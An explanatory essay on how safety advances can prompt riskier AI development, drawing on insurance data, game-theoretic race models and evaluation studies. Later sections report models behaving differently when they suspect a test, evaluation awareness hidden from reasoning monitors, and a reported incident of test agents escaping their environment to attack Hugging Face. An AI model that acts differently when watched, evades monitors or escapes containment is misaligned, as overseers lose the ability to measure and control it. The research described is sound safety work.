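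Insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions across 49 states by mid-2026, according to a count cited in Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, which describes their rollout as limited. An insurer that files an exclusion may use it but doesn't have to. Insurers may hesitate because Marsh, the biggest insurance broker, has said it will advise clients to go elsewhere if an insurer imposes one.

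Policies written specifically for AI exist, but they are small. Munich Re's policy for errors by AI models pays up to $50 million. Lewin-Smith says cover in the billions "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Some of these policies directly discourage risk compensation. Bloomberg Law describes policies that cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, so a customer who uses the model for a riskier purpose loses the cover. Insurers also often run simulations to estimate how likely a system is to make errors before they agree to cover it, which gives them some basis for charging careless firms more.

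Frontier developers, then, have too little insurance against a true catastrophe for it to make them careless. Trout adds that their ordinary policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. But a lack of insurance makes a developer more careful only if it would have to pay for the harm itself. If it couldn't pay, or a court wouldn't hold it responsible, the victims would bear the loss.

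The victims' insurers may also have to pay. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by a British law firm, suggests that the victim's cyber policy may well cover such an attack, while the policies of the company operating the agents might not. The victim's insurer would then be paying for risks taken by a company it had never inspected and couldn't charge a premium, unless it could recover the money from that company.

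### Expecting a government rescue

Trout uses the term "charity hazard" for the carelessness that comes from expecting the government to help after a disaster. He thinks it requires a disaster big enough to force an emergency response and an industry too important to let fail. The help could be a bailout, cheap loans, favourable contracts, relief for victims or emergency crews to contain the damage.

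Suppose the developer in the example expects the government to cover half its loss. It now stands to lose only 10, so it deploys at any risk short of certainty. It would deploy even at the original risk of 60 percent, which gives society an expected payoff of −585. A safety advance that cuts the risk to 20 percent then improves society's payoff by 400, to −185. Without the expected bailout, the same advance made society worse off because it persuaded the developer to deploy. Moral hazard can therefore be so strong that a safety advance cannot make the developer any more willing to deploy.

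Trout argues that US administrations of both parties increasingly see AI as critical to the economy and national security, which makes a government bailout more plausible. According to Hindustan Times, some people in the industry have openly called for a government liability backstop. But when Trout looked briefly at the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, he found that government charity was quite limited. The companies responsible did rely on public emergency services and funds, but the government ultimately got its money back. He also notes that the more likely a disaster is to provoke a regulatory backlash, the less a company can count on a bailout.

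### Relying on other people's safety work

A developer may also take less care because it expects someone else to catch its mistakes. Suppose its own tests find 90 percent of dangerous faults, and a government evaluator then finds 80 percent of the rest, so 2 percent get through. If the developer relies on the evaluator and cuts its testing until it finds only half the faults, 10 percent get through, assuming the evaluator still finds 80 percent of those that remain. The developer saves money on testing, and the public bears most of the harm from the faults that both miss.

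Independent researchers could have a similar effect. Guest and colleagues warn that if publicly funded alignment work mainly makes AI more useful, it may just replace work that companies would have done anyway. Companies have much less commercial reason to work on preventing rare catastrophes, so outside work on that problem should replace less of their own.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how this kind of reliance can cause a safety rule to reduce safety. In the paper's model, a base developer builds a general-purpose AI, and a second firm adapts it for a particular job. The second firm can make the AI safer but not less safe. Safer products earn more revenue, which the two firms share, and each pays for the safety it adds.

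In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the two firms split the revenue equally, each gets 0.5 for every unit of safety, so it adds safety until its marginal cost reaches 0.5, which happens at 0.25 units. The final level of safety is then 0.5, and each firm makes a profit of about 0.19.

Now a regulator requires the adapting firm to bring the product to a safety level of at least 0.4. The base developer can stop doing safety work, because the law will make the other firm do it. The adapting firm then has to add the whole 0.4, which costs it 0.16 and brings in 0.2, so it stays in business. The base developer also gets 0.2, at no cost. That is slightly more than its earlier profit, so it does stop, and the rule lowers safety from 0.5 to 0.4.

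Without the rule, the base developer couldn't have gained by doing this. The adapting firm would have added its usual 0.25 and stopped, leaving the base developer with only 0.125.

With an equal split, any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety. Below 0.375, the base developer earns more by continuing its own safety work. Laufer and colleagues give the example of a standard of 0.49, which barely reduces safety. But they prove that some standard below the unregulated level will lower safety for any split in which both firms get a share. A standard above 0.5 can't lower safety as long as both firms stay in the market, although the base developer may still leave most of the safety work to the other firm.

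Regulating both firms can make the product safer and increase both firms' profits. If the base developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, each firm adds 0.5. This doubles safety and raises each firm's profit from about 0.19 to 0.25. The firms couldn't rely on a voluntary agreement, because once the base developer had done its part, the adapting firm would earn more by adding only 0.25 than by adding 0.5. Laufer and colleagues prove that both firms gain when the regulator sets each standard slightly above the safety level reached without regulation and raises the finished product's standard by twice as much as the base developer's.

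Preventing the backfire takes less than this. In the example, requiring the base developer to maintain its existing 0.25 would be enough, since the adapting firm would then add its own 0.25.

In this model, customers pay for safety and no bystanders are harmed. A weak rule backfires in the model only if the base developer was already doing safety work because it was profitable. If customers would pay nothing extra for protection against a pandemic, the base developer might do no work on it, and a weak rule would have nothing to displace. The model therefore fits everyday reliability better than catastrophic risk.

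### What a developer stands to lose

Developers bear some of the harm themselves, especially from frequent accidents that affect their customers. Trout gives the example of hallucinations, where a chatbot presents invented claims as fact. Hallucinations discourage businesses from using AI for important work, so a company that solved the problem would have a big advantage over its competitors. A company can't count on a similar advantage from preventing a rare catastrophe.

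A catastrophe could still cost a developer far more than its legal bill. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a public and regulatory backlash hurt the profits of the whole US nuclear industry and slowed its growth. The American plant owners realised that one careless operator could ruin them all, so they set up a body to inspect each other's plants and later linked it to an insurer they owned jointly. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years. An AI company that expects a similar backlash has a strong reason to be careful.

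However, the nuclear companies did this only after the accident, even though they already had liability insurance. The accident also damaged the whole industry's reputation, so the company responsible bore only part of that damage. This is a particular problem among rivals.

The AI companies' search for insurance suggests they take liability seriously. A company that expected to go bankrupt and leave its victims unpaid would have little reason to want billions of dollars of cover. It might still want some cover to reassure investors and regulators, which Hindustan Times says is a selling point of the specialist policies.

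The people who run AI companies would also die in a human extinction, and might well suffer in a lesser catastrophe. If this raised the developer's loss in the example from 20 to 500, the developer would deploy only if the risk were below 2 percent. The valley would shrink to the range between 1.5 and 2 percent, and cutting the risk from 60 to 20 percent would no longer lead to a release. But this personal stake protects much less against a disaster that the developer would expect to survive, such as a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals in another country.

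## What changes when developers or states are racing?

Trammell's developer and the selfish developer in the dangerous valley both decide alone. A developer with a rival has another reason to hurry, because while it holds back, a rival company may take its customers or a rival state may gain a military advantage. A safety advance may also reach both rivals, and each may then respond to the other's behaviour as well as to the advance. Whether the advance helped depends on the total risk after everyone has responded.

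Most models of technology races are used to study how competition affects safety, and fewer to study how a safety advance affects the race, although their equations often imply an answer to that too.

### States that can choose a riskier version

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a paper by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models two states competing for the strategic advantage that a technology such as military AI would bring. Each state decides when to deploy the technology and which version to use. A more capable version gives it a better chance of winning but increases the danger of a disaster for both sides, such as an accidental war. Waiting gives a state time to learn how to reduce the danger, but the rival may win in the meantime. Enmity, in the model, is how badly each state would suffer if the other won.

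In the model, if the states are not yet deploying the riskiest versions, work that makes those versions safer will reduce risk less than expected, or will even raise it.

A much simpler example shows why, and why enmity matters. Suppose a disaster would do a state 100 units of harm. A cautious version of the technology has a 2 percent chance of causing one. A reckless version is more dangerous, but makes the state 30 percentage points less likely to lose the race. Losing does 30 units of harm if the rivals are moderately hostile and 60 if they are bitter enemies.

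For a moderately hostile state, the better odds of winning are worth 30 percent of 30, or 9. The cautious version already carries an expected loss from disaster of 2, so the state switches to the reckless version once that version's risk of disaster falls below 11 percent. For a bitter enemy, the better odds are worth 18, so it switches below 20 percent. The table shows the risk from one state's deployment.

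| Risk of the reckless version | Moderate enmity | High enmity |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Cautious version, 2% | Cautious version, 2% |
| 18% | Cautious version, 2% | Reckless version, 18% |
| 10% | Reckless version, 10% | Reckless version, 10% |
| 5% | Reckless version, 5% | Reckless version, 5% |
| 1% | Reckless version, 1% | Reckless version, 1% |

A safety advance that cuts the reckless version's risk from 18 to 10 percent lowers the risk between bitter enemies by 8 percentage points, because they were using that version anyway. Between moderate rivals it raises the risk by 8 points, because it persuades them to start. (The offset share can't be calculated for the moderate rivals, for the same reason as in the dangerous valley: nobody was using the thing that became safer.)

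In both columns, further safety gains reduce the risk once the states have switched. Bitter enemies switch while the technology is still quite dangerous, so safety work starts to help them at a lower level of safety. This doesn't justify enmity, because when the reckless version has a risk of 18 percent, reducing enmity from high to moderate cuts the actual risk from 18 to 2 percent, twice the reduction that the safety advance achieved.

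The example treats the two states as equally advanced. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind will usually leave a risky technology alone until it catches up, if the rivalry is moderate or the state is not very capable. But if the rivalry is bitter and the state is close behind, it gambles on a technology it doesn't yet understand, and the shared risk falls if that state catches up. By the reasoning in the table, giving the trailing state a better safeguard would help if it was already gambling but might tempt it to start if it wasn't.

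### Does rivalry increase compensation or reduce it?

In the table, safety work is more likely to help when the rivals are bitter enemies, which seems to conflict with Trammell's expectation that arms races make compensation worse. The two views differ on whether rivals can still take more risk. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the most capable version a state can deploy is the best one it knows how to build, so once it has deployed that version, it can't offset further safety gains by choosing a riskier one. Trammell's basic model has no such limit.

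Adding a rival to Trammell's formula shows how much depends on this. Suppose two developers share the danger, so the probability of survival is e^(−(*C*₁ + *C*₂)/*S*). Each gains one unit of utility from each unit of its own capability, as before, but now loses half a unit for each unit the other has. If they survive, each therefore gets *C* − *C*/2 + *k* when their capabilities are equal. As in the original model, each adds capability until its utility equals *S*, so

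*C* = 2(*S* − *k*)

This is twice the capability each would choose if it didn't care how much the other had. In the next table, *k* = 1 and safety work doubles from 2 to 4.

| | Capability of each developer | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No rivalry, with or without a ceiling of 3 | 1, rising to 3 | 63%, rising to 78% |
| Rivalry, no ceiling | 2, rising to 6 | 86%, rising to 95% |
| Rivalry, ceiling of 3 | 2, rising to 3 | 86%, falling to 78% |

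Without a ceiling, rivalry doubles the response, since each developer adds four units of capability instead of two. The risk rises by fewer percentage points only because it was already so high. With a ceiling, the rivals were already close to the limit, so each can add only one unit and the risk falls. They still offset about 62 percent of the gain, because the risk would have fallen to 63 percent if they had stayed at *C* = 2. But the same safety advance raises the risk when there is no rivalry.

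So rivalry makes developers respond more strongly while they are below the ceiling, but it also leaves them closer to the ceiling to begin with. Trammell's expectation fits rivals that are well below the ceiling, while the result for bitter enemies fits rivals that have almost reached it.

For AI companies, the answer may depend on the decision. A company that already sells its best model to everyone who will pay can't do much more with that model, but it can still move computing power into building the next one.

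### Companies that can speed up

In Gan's model, three companies choose how fast to approach an AI that surpasses human scientists. They compete for a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves a company's chance of winning it. A catastrophe at any of them ruins all three, but each company considers only its own share of the danger that its speed adds. A racing company will therefore accept another month's delay only if this lowers the cumulative hazard, roughly the expected number of catastrophes, by at least 0.083. If one rule set the pace for all three, a reduction of 0.0025 would be enough.

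Gan then makes safety research more productive and lets the companies respond. The second column of the table gives the risk if they use 50 percent of their computing power for capability research, as they did before the improvement.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk with behaviour unchanged | Research share after responding | Actual risk | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% | – |
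| 1.25 times | 63% | 61% | 66% | 26% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 78% | 59% | 34% |
| 2 times | 32% | 95% | 44% | 29% |

In this race, compensation offsets about a quarter to a third of the safety gain. The share is lower in the last row than in the one above, even though the safety gain is larger, because the companies must keep 5 percent of their computing power in safety research and have already moved the rest to capability research.

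Requiring more safety research has a similar effect. If every company must devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety instead of 5 percent, the racing companies put the remaining 75 percent into capability research, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53.6 percent. Adding a common limit on the pace of research lowers the risk to 4.1 percent.

Risk compensation accounts for only about 8 points of the gap between 53.6 and 4.1 percent. If the companies had stayed at 50 percent capability research, the risk would have been about 46 percent, judging by interpolation from the table. The rest of the gap exists because the companies were already racing, and a requirement to do safety research doesn't slow them down. Gan applies the same argument to the audits in the White House Accord of September 2026.

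Gan's numbers describe a scenario and don't estimate the danger from any real company. If the assumed risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, a common rule lowers the risk to 3.8 percent, so the benefit of slowing everyone shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. The number of companies also matters a lot. Two racing companies would put 11 percent of their computing power into capability research, with a 53 percent risk, while four or five would put in 95 percent, with an 81 percent risk.

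A company can't reduce the risk much by slowing down alone. If one of the three adopts the pace that would be best for all of them, the other two slow only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. That reduction is about a quarter of what the common rule achieves.

### When rivals also choose how much safety work to do

Gan fixes how much safety work the companies do, so they cannot respond to a safety advance by doing less. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) lets each player buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a player's chance of winning the race, and each player has its own chance of causing a disaster that hurts everyone.

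Their main interest is in what happens when computing power becomes cheaper. This isn't a safety advance, but it can affect safety in either direction, since players can use the extra computing power to make their systems safer or stronger. Let α measure how fast safety improves with the computing power spent on it, β how fast performance improves with the computing power spent on that, and θ how much harder better performance makes it to keep a system safe. For identical players, cheaper computing power makes a disaster more likely if and only if

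θ > α/β

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so safety and performance each double when the players put four times as much computing power into them. If the players quadruple the computing power for both, the added safety doubles the odds of avoiding a disaster, while the added performance divides those odds by 2^θ. The two effects cancel if θ = 1. The odds halve if θ = 2 and rise by a factor of about 1.4 if θ = 0.5.

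We can use the same equations to work out what happens if safety work becomes more productive. Suppose two identical players have θ = 1, the loss from a disaster is half the value of the prize, and the chance of a disaster starts at 36 percent. Doubling the productivity of safety work would cut this to 21 percent if both players kept their spending the same. But each player responds by spending about 12 percent less on safety and twice as much on performance, so the risk falls only to 29 percent, and the offset share is about 55 percent.

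This figure combines crowding out with risk compensation. The players do less safety work because each unit is now more effective, and they also build more powerful systems. The offset share would change with θ and with the severity of the disaster, and nobody has measured either for frontier AI.

### Releasing a system before testing it

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies deciding whether to release an AI system immediately or test it privately first. The company that releases first gains a larger share of the market. If that company's system is unsafe, it may cause a catastrophe, and the company pays for only part of the harm.

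When the system is very likely to be unsafe, neither company releases it early. At a somewhat lower level of danger, the companies would earn more in total if both released early, because this would show whether the technology was safe. But each would rather wait and learn from the other's release, so too few of them release early. At a still lower level, the companies enter a race to the bottom and both release early, even though they would earn more in total by waiting. A safety advance can therefore move the companies from waiting to racing.

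Suppose the two companies' systems are so similar that either both are safe or neither is, and both companies use the same test, which catches 90 percent of unsafe systems. If there is a 30 percent chance that the systems are unsafe, testing them before release leaves a 3 percent chance of a catastrophe. A new alignment technique then cuts the chance that the systems are unsafe to 10 percent. With testing, the chance of a catastrophe would fall to 1 percent. If both companies instead skip the test to release early, it rises to 10 percent, and the offset share is 450 percent. Choi and colleagues show only that such a change of behaviour is possible, and how much it would raise the risk depends on how likely the systems are to be unsafe, before and after the new technique, and how many unsafe systems the test catches.

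Better testing, which is also a safety advance, can make a race to the bottom either more or less likely. A company with accurate private tests doesn't need to release a system to find out whether it is safe, so the two companies together have less reason to release early. But it also has less to learn from waiting to see what happens to its rival's customers, as a company with poor tests might, and it still loses market share while it waits.

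### Rivals that might slow down together

Fudenberg and Koh (*Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, 2026) ask when two competing firms would slow down without the government forcing them to. In their model, safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm's capabilities stay within what this knowledge can handle. Beyond that point, both firms face a constant or rising chance of a disaster that ends their profits for good. The firms can race at full speed, pause, or keep pace with safety knowledge.

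In this model, faster growth in safety knowledge makes the firms more likely to keep to its pace, but a safeguard that lowers the chance of disaster when they go too fast makes them more likely to race.

Suppose two firms' profits grow by 10 percent a year if both race, and safety knowledge advances half as fast as the racing firms do. If both firms instead keep pace with safety knowledge, their profits grow by 5 percent a year and there is no danger. If racing brings a constant 6 percent yearly risk of disaster, the extra 5 points of growth don't make up for that risk, and both firms are better off keeping pace. A safeguard that halves the risk to 3 percent makes racing more profitable for both. If they then race, the actual risk rises from zero to 3 percent a year.

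Suppose instead that researchers raise the growth of safety knowledge from half to four-fifths of full speed. Keeping pace with it then gives 8 percent growth, so racing adds only 2 points. The firms would be better off keeping pace even if the hazard from racing were only 3 percent.

Two rivals may race even when both would be better off not racing, because each might do better still by pulling ahead alone. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the hazard is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning a situation in which neither firm gains by changing its own behaviour. At intermediate levels, racing and keeping pace are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. Only a high hazard rules out racing. Faster safety progress alone can't rule it out, because racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety knowledge grows almost as fast as capabilities can.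 Keeping pace is harder to sustain if firms can hide their latest models from each other for a long time.

In *Racing to Ruin*, the other 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, each firm develops its technology at a fixed speed until it stops for good, and the danger disappears once both have stopped. Fudenberg and Koh take the danger at each level of technology as given and work out how far the firms will go. The stopping rule implies something about safety advances, although the model isn't about them.

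If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, it continues only while the yearly growth in profits from going further exceeds the yearly risk of disaster. Suppose going further raises a firm's profits by 10 percent a year, whatever AI its rival has, and the yearly risk starts at zero and rises by 2 percentage points each year. Both firms stop after five years, and the chance of a disaster by then is 22 percent. If a safety advance halves the rate at which the risk rises, they stop after ten years instead, and the chance of a disaster is 39 percent. With the same advance, stopping after five years would have reduced the chance to 12 percent.

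This is a backfire with an offset share of about 266 percent, but rivalry didn't cause it. A firm with no competitor would have stopped at the same two points, because in this example a rival's technology doesn't affect how much a firm gains from going further. Rivalry matters when firms are slow to find out that a rival has stopped. Racing forever can then be an equilibrium, in which disaster is eventually certain. A safety advance that lowers the hazard without removing it only delays the disaster, but the delay could still be worth a lot if it gives people time to find a way out.

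### An experiment on racing

All these models assume that the players calculate well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, observed how people behaved in a simple race. They recruited 338 participants through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in research, and matched them online in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company developing a technology.

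In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half, and Unsafe also paid more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each later round had a 20 percent chance of ending it. The player ahead at the end won a 100-unit prize, or the two split it if they tied. But a player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, multiplied by the fraction of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe.

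Lowering the maximum is similar to making a technology safer, so the experiment is a small test of risk compensation. Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that people would choose Unsafe more often with a maximum of 60 percent than with 90 percent. They found no significant difference (t = −0.01), even though each Unsafe choice was a third less dangerous with the lower maximum. This suggests an offset share near zero, although one comparison can't rule out a small response.

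This is surprising because game theory predicts a large response. When Fernández Domingos and Han limit players to four simple strategies, the equilibrium at 90 percent is for both players to start Safe and then copy each other, so they stay Safe throughout, while at 60 percent both play Unsafe throughout. Real participants often chose Unsafe in every group. The contrast with the 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, was larger but not statistically significant in their analysis of the rounds after the first.

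The rival's behaviour had a clearer effect. In one of the fullest analyses, when the players were level and a participant had just played Safe, the odds of the participant switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. That would raise an even chance of switching to about 65 percent. If AI companies behave the same way, a safety advance that tempts one of them to take more risk could also lead rivals to take more risk, even if they would not have responded to the advance itself.

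The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, a participant's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 26 percent lower for each step they were ahead. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and was no longer significant when the researchers excluded each participant's first choice. When the participant had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they caution that the results don't show that one player's choice caused the other's.

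The experiment can't show whether rivalry increases risk compensation, because everyone in it had a rival. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, while in the models a disaster hurts both sides. Each pair also faced the same maximum danger throughout, so no one saw the race become safer partway through.

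## What if a safety advance looks larger than it is?

Most of the developers modelled so far know how dangerous their systems are. Real developers act on what they believe, and a safety advance can change their beliefs much more than it changes the risk.

Suppose a company sells a model to one group of customers. The model has a 10 percent chance of causing a serious incident, which is the most risk the company will accept. Its engineers add a safeguard, and tests suggest that the chance has fallen to 2 percent, but the true figure is 8 percent. The company then sells the model to five groups of the same kind. It expects a total risk of about 10 percent (1 − 0.98⁵), but the actual risk is 34 percent (1 − 0.92⁵). With accurate tests, it would have stayed with one group, since even two would have brought the risk to 15 percent. The offset share is about 1,300 percent, because the safeguard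 removed 2 points of risk and the expansion added 26.

If the company had planned to serve all five groups anyway, the safeguard would have cut the risk from 41 to 34 percent, no matter how wrong the tests were.

### Misjudgement in Trammell's model

In Trammell's model, a developer with safety work *S* chooses capability *C* = *S* − *k*, and the risk is 1 − e^(−*C*/*S*). He also considers a developer that always thinks there has been twice as much safety work as there really has, and so chooses *C* = 2*S* − *k*. With *k* = 1, doubling safety work from 2 to 4 raises the risk from 39 to 53 percent for an accurate developer and from 78 to 83 percent for the overconfident one. Overconfidence makes the developer much more dangerous at both levels of safety work, but the added safety work increases risk in both cases.

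The outcome is worse if the developer overrates each further improvement. In the next table, the developer judged safety correctly when *S* was 2. Safety work then doubles to 4, and the developer's response depends on how much safety work it thinks there is.

| What the developer believes *S* is now | Capability it chooses | Actual risk (39% before) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (notices no improvement) | 1 | 22% |
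| 2.5 | 1.5 | 31% |
| 4 (correct) | 3 | 53% |
| 8 | 7 | 83% |

The same safety work can therefore help or backfire depending on how effective it looks. Trammell concludes that, other things equal, people should prefer safety work that seems less effective than it is. The extreme case would be to make a system safer without its developer knowing, but this would be difficult because the developer generally has to know about a technique to use it.

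A ceiling on capability changes the result for constant overconfidence. If the ceiling is 3, the developer that always doubles its estimate has already reached the ceiling when *S* is 2, so doubling safety work from there cuts its risk from 78 to 53 percent. The same doubling still raises the accurate developer's risk.

### Systems that only seem safe

Guest and colleagues describe three ways alignment work could create a false sense of security. A system may seem aligned when it isn't. A technique may work on today's systems but fail on stronger ones. And companies may do safety work mainly to look responsible.

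Their example of a system that only seems aligned is a robot that was supposed to learn to grasp objects. It put its hand between the camera and the object, so the people judging it thought it was holding the object. Misuse safeguards can mislead in a similar way when the developer thinks it has blocked dangerous requests and users then find a wording that gets past the block.

A newer worry is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. If a model behaves better in tests than in real use, a good result overstates its safety. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them which was which. Each model's score was how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89,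 and the newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

This measures whether models can recognise a test when asked. It doesn't show that they think about it unprompted or behave differently as a result. The transcripts also contain clues unrelated to testing. All the models tended to rate conversations with Claude models as more like real use. Among real-use transcripts, the model that produced the transcript explained about 11 percent of the variation in ratings.

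The evidence on behaviour is mixed. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots in simulation and checked their written reasoning for signs that they suspected a test. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash voiced this suspicion, it acted unsafely in 24 percent of episodes, compared with 39 percent otherwise. At those rates, a model that suspected a test in a fifth of its test episodes and never in real use would have a measured unsafe rate of 36 percent, compared with 39 percent in real use. If it suspected a test in every test episode, the measured rate would be 24 percent. But the comparison doesn't prove that suspicion caused the better behaviour, since an obviously dangerous request may both look like a test and be easier to refuse.

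A model that suspects it is being tested isn't always more careful. In one *SayDo* episode, the model noted in its reasoning that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be correct, but it poured the liquid because "the eval probably wants the pour done". *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) similarly links compliance to a model treating the test as a measure of its capabilities, and argues that a single rate of evaluation awareness is a poor guide to safety. Some models may also behave worse in a simulation because nothing they do there has consequences, in which case the test overstates the danger.

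Experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested provide better evidence of cause. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes one on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers suppressed patterns of internal activity that had become more prominent during alignment training, including one associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. This suggests that part of its apparent improvement depended on recognising tests, although suppressing a pattern associated with suspicious content might also make a model less alert to genuinely suspicious content.

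A study by the AI company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, summarised by Bharadwaj, found that newer open models more often mention that they are being tested, and that this inflates their safety scores. But researchers who inserted such remarks into open models' reasoning, or removed them, found only small changes in the models' answers. Evaluation awareness is therefore common and growing, but nobody yet knows how much it inflates safety results in general.

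Developers can look for evaluation awareness by monitoring the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Li and colleagues treat the awareness they find this way as a lower bound, since a model may recognise a test without writing that down. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Anthropic's Mythos behaved as if it knew about a test, but its written reasoning showed no sign of this. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no written mentions of testing in most of the open models it examined, and warns that monitoring outputs will miss awareness that models act on but don't express. Monitoring meant to prevent a false sense of security could therefore add to it if a developer takes a lack of written mentions as proof of honest behaviour.

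### Methods that stop working on stronger models

A safeguard that works now can still mislead people if they assume it will keep working. Guest and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, which behaved badly in public in 2023. They think Microsoft could have prevented much of this by training the model on people's preferences, but that its failure to do so may have been good for the world. The technique might not have worked on more capable systems, and a well-behaved Bing could have persuaded people that the problem was solved. Instead, the episode made more people aware of alignment problems without doing much harm.

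There is little direct evidence on how often safety advances look larger than they are. Measuring this would take a study that applied the same safeguard to increasingly strong models and recorded how well people thought it worked. But there is some evidence that results on weak models are a poor guide to strong ones. Behavioural testing may also become less reliable if newer models are better at recognising tests.

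A weak model can also look safe because it is incompetent. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on several safety tests for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weakest models in the group, had the best score on AgentHarm, a test that measures how much of a harmful task the agent completes. It may have refused the tasks or tried and failed, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two. If it tried and failed, a stronger model that was equally willing to help would be more dangerous.

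### Safety-washing

Safety-washing means presenting work as a safety improvement when it does little or nothing to reduce risk. It is easiest when a safety score rises with a model's capability, because a company can then train a bigger model and report the higher score as progress on safety.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked how many safety benchmarks, or standard tests, have this problem. They gave 26 chat models 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, and combined each model's results into one capability score. They then correlated the models' rankings on this score with their rankings on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other.

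| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knows everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| BBQ, clear questions | Avoids social bias | 0.77 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to evade its safeguards | −0.31 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoids social bias | −0.37 |
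| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Around half of the benchmarks in the study were closely correlated with capability. The improvements can still be real, since a more knowledgeable model may repeat fewer misconceptions. But the bottom row shows that more capable models also have more knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. A company that published only the top four scores could appear to be making its models safer while they became more dangerous.

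In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) later reached a similar conclusion with more models, running 53 of them on 56 benchmarks. Models' rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour often correlated more strongly with capability than with rankings on other tests of the same property, although more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. Tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, or wrongly refuses harmless ones, were exceptions. The patterns held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

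Both studies find problems with how developers use BBQ, a popular test of bias. Ren and colleagues criticised Google DeepMind for reporting the clear BBQ questions as a safety measure, although the test's creators had included them only as a comparison. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ is often the only measure of bias in recent commercial releases, and that it tracks reasoning more closely than other tests of bias. In one question, a man and a woman often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose the man because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

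A system can score well on some tests without making any judgment. Wang and colleagues examined R-Judge, a test in which models label records of an agent's actions as safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A program that called every record unsafe would catch all the unsafe ones, and 52.7 percent of its warnings would be correct, for a score of 0.69. Five of the 21 models they tested scored lower, even though all five could tell safe from unsafe to some extent.

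A company can also choose which test to quote. Llama-3.1-8B ranked first on AgentHarm but second to last at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. GPT-4.1-nano was best at resisting them but ranked 13th on AgentHarm. Wang and colleagues ran each model only once per benchmark and call their analysis exploratory. They also point out that the tests measure different things, so the rankings can differ without any test being wrong, and no single score can represent an agent's safety.

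None of this shows how often companies mislead people on purpose. Ren and colleagues suggest three reasons for safety-washing: companies want to look responsible, researchers want grants, and people tend to label anything by a well-known safety team as safety work. Only the first two involve a motive to mislead, but all three have the same effect on a manager or regulator who believes the score. According to *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), these scores influence pre-release tests, rules for buying AI and the documents that companies publish about their models, yet researchers rarely check what the scores measure.

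### Evaluations that make people more careful

An evaluation can also reveal that a system is more dangerous than its developer thought. In Trammell's model, suppose *S* is 2 but the developer thinks it is 4. With *k* = 1, the developer chooses *C* = 3, and the risk is 78 percent. If a test corrects the mistake, the developer cuts *C* to 1, and the risk falls to 39 percent even though the safeguards haven't improved.

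Accurate information can raise the risk if a developer learns that its system is safer than it had thought. If *S* is really 4 and the developer had thought it was 2, learning the true value raises the risk from 22 to 53 percent through ordinary risk compensation.

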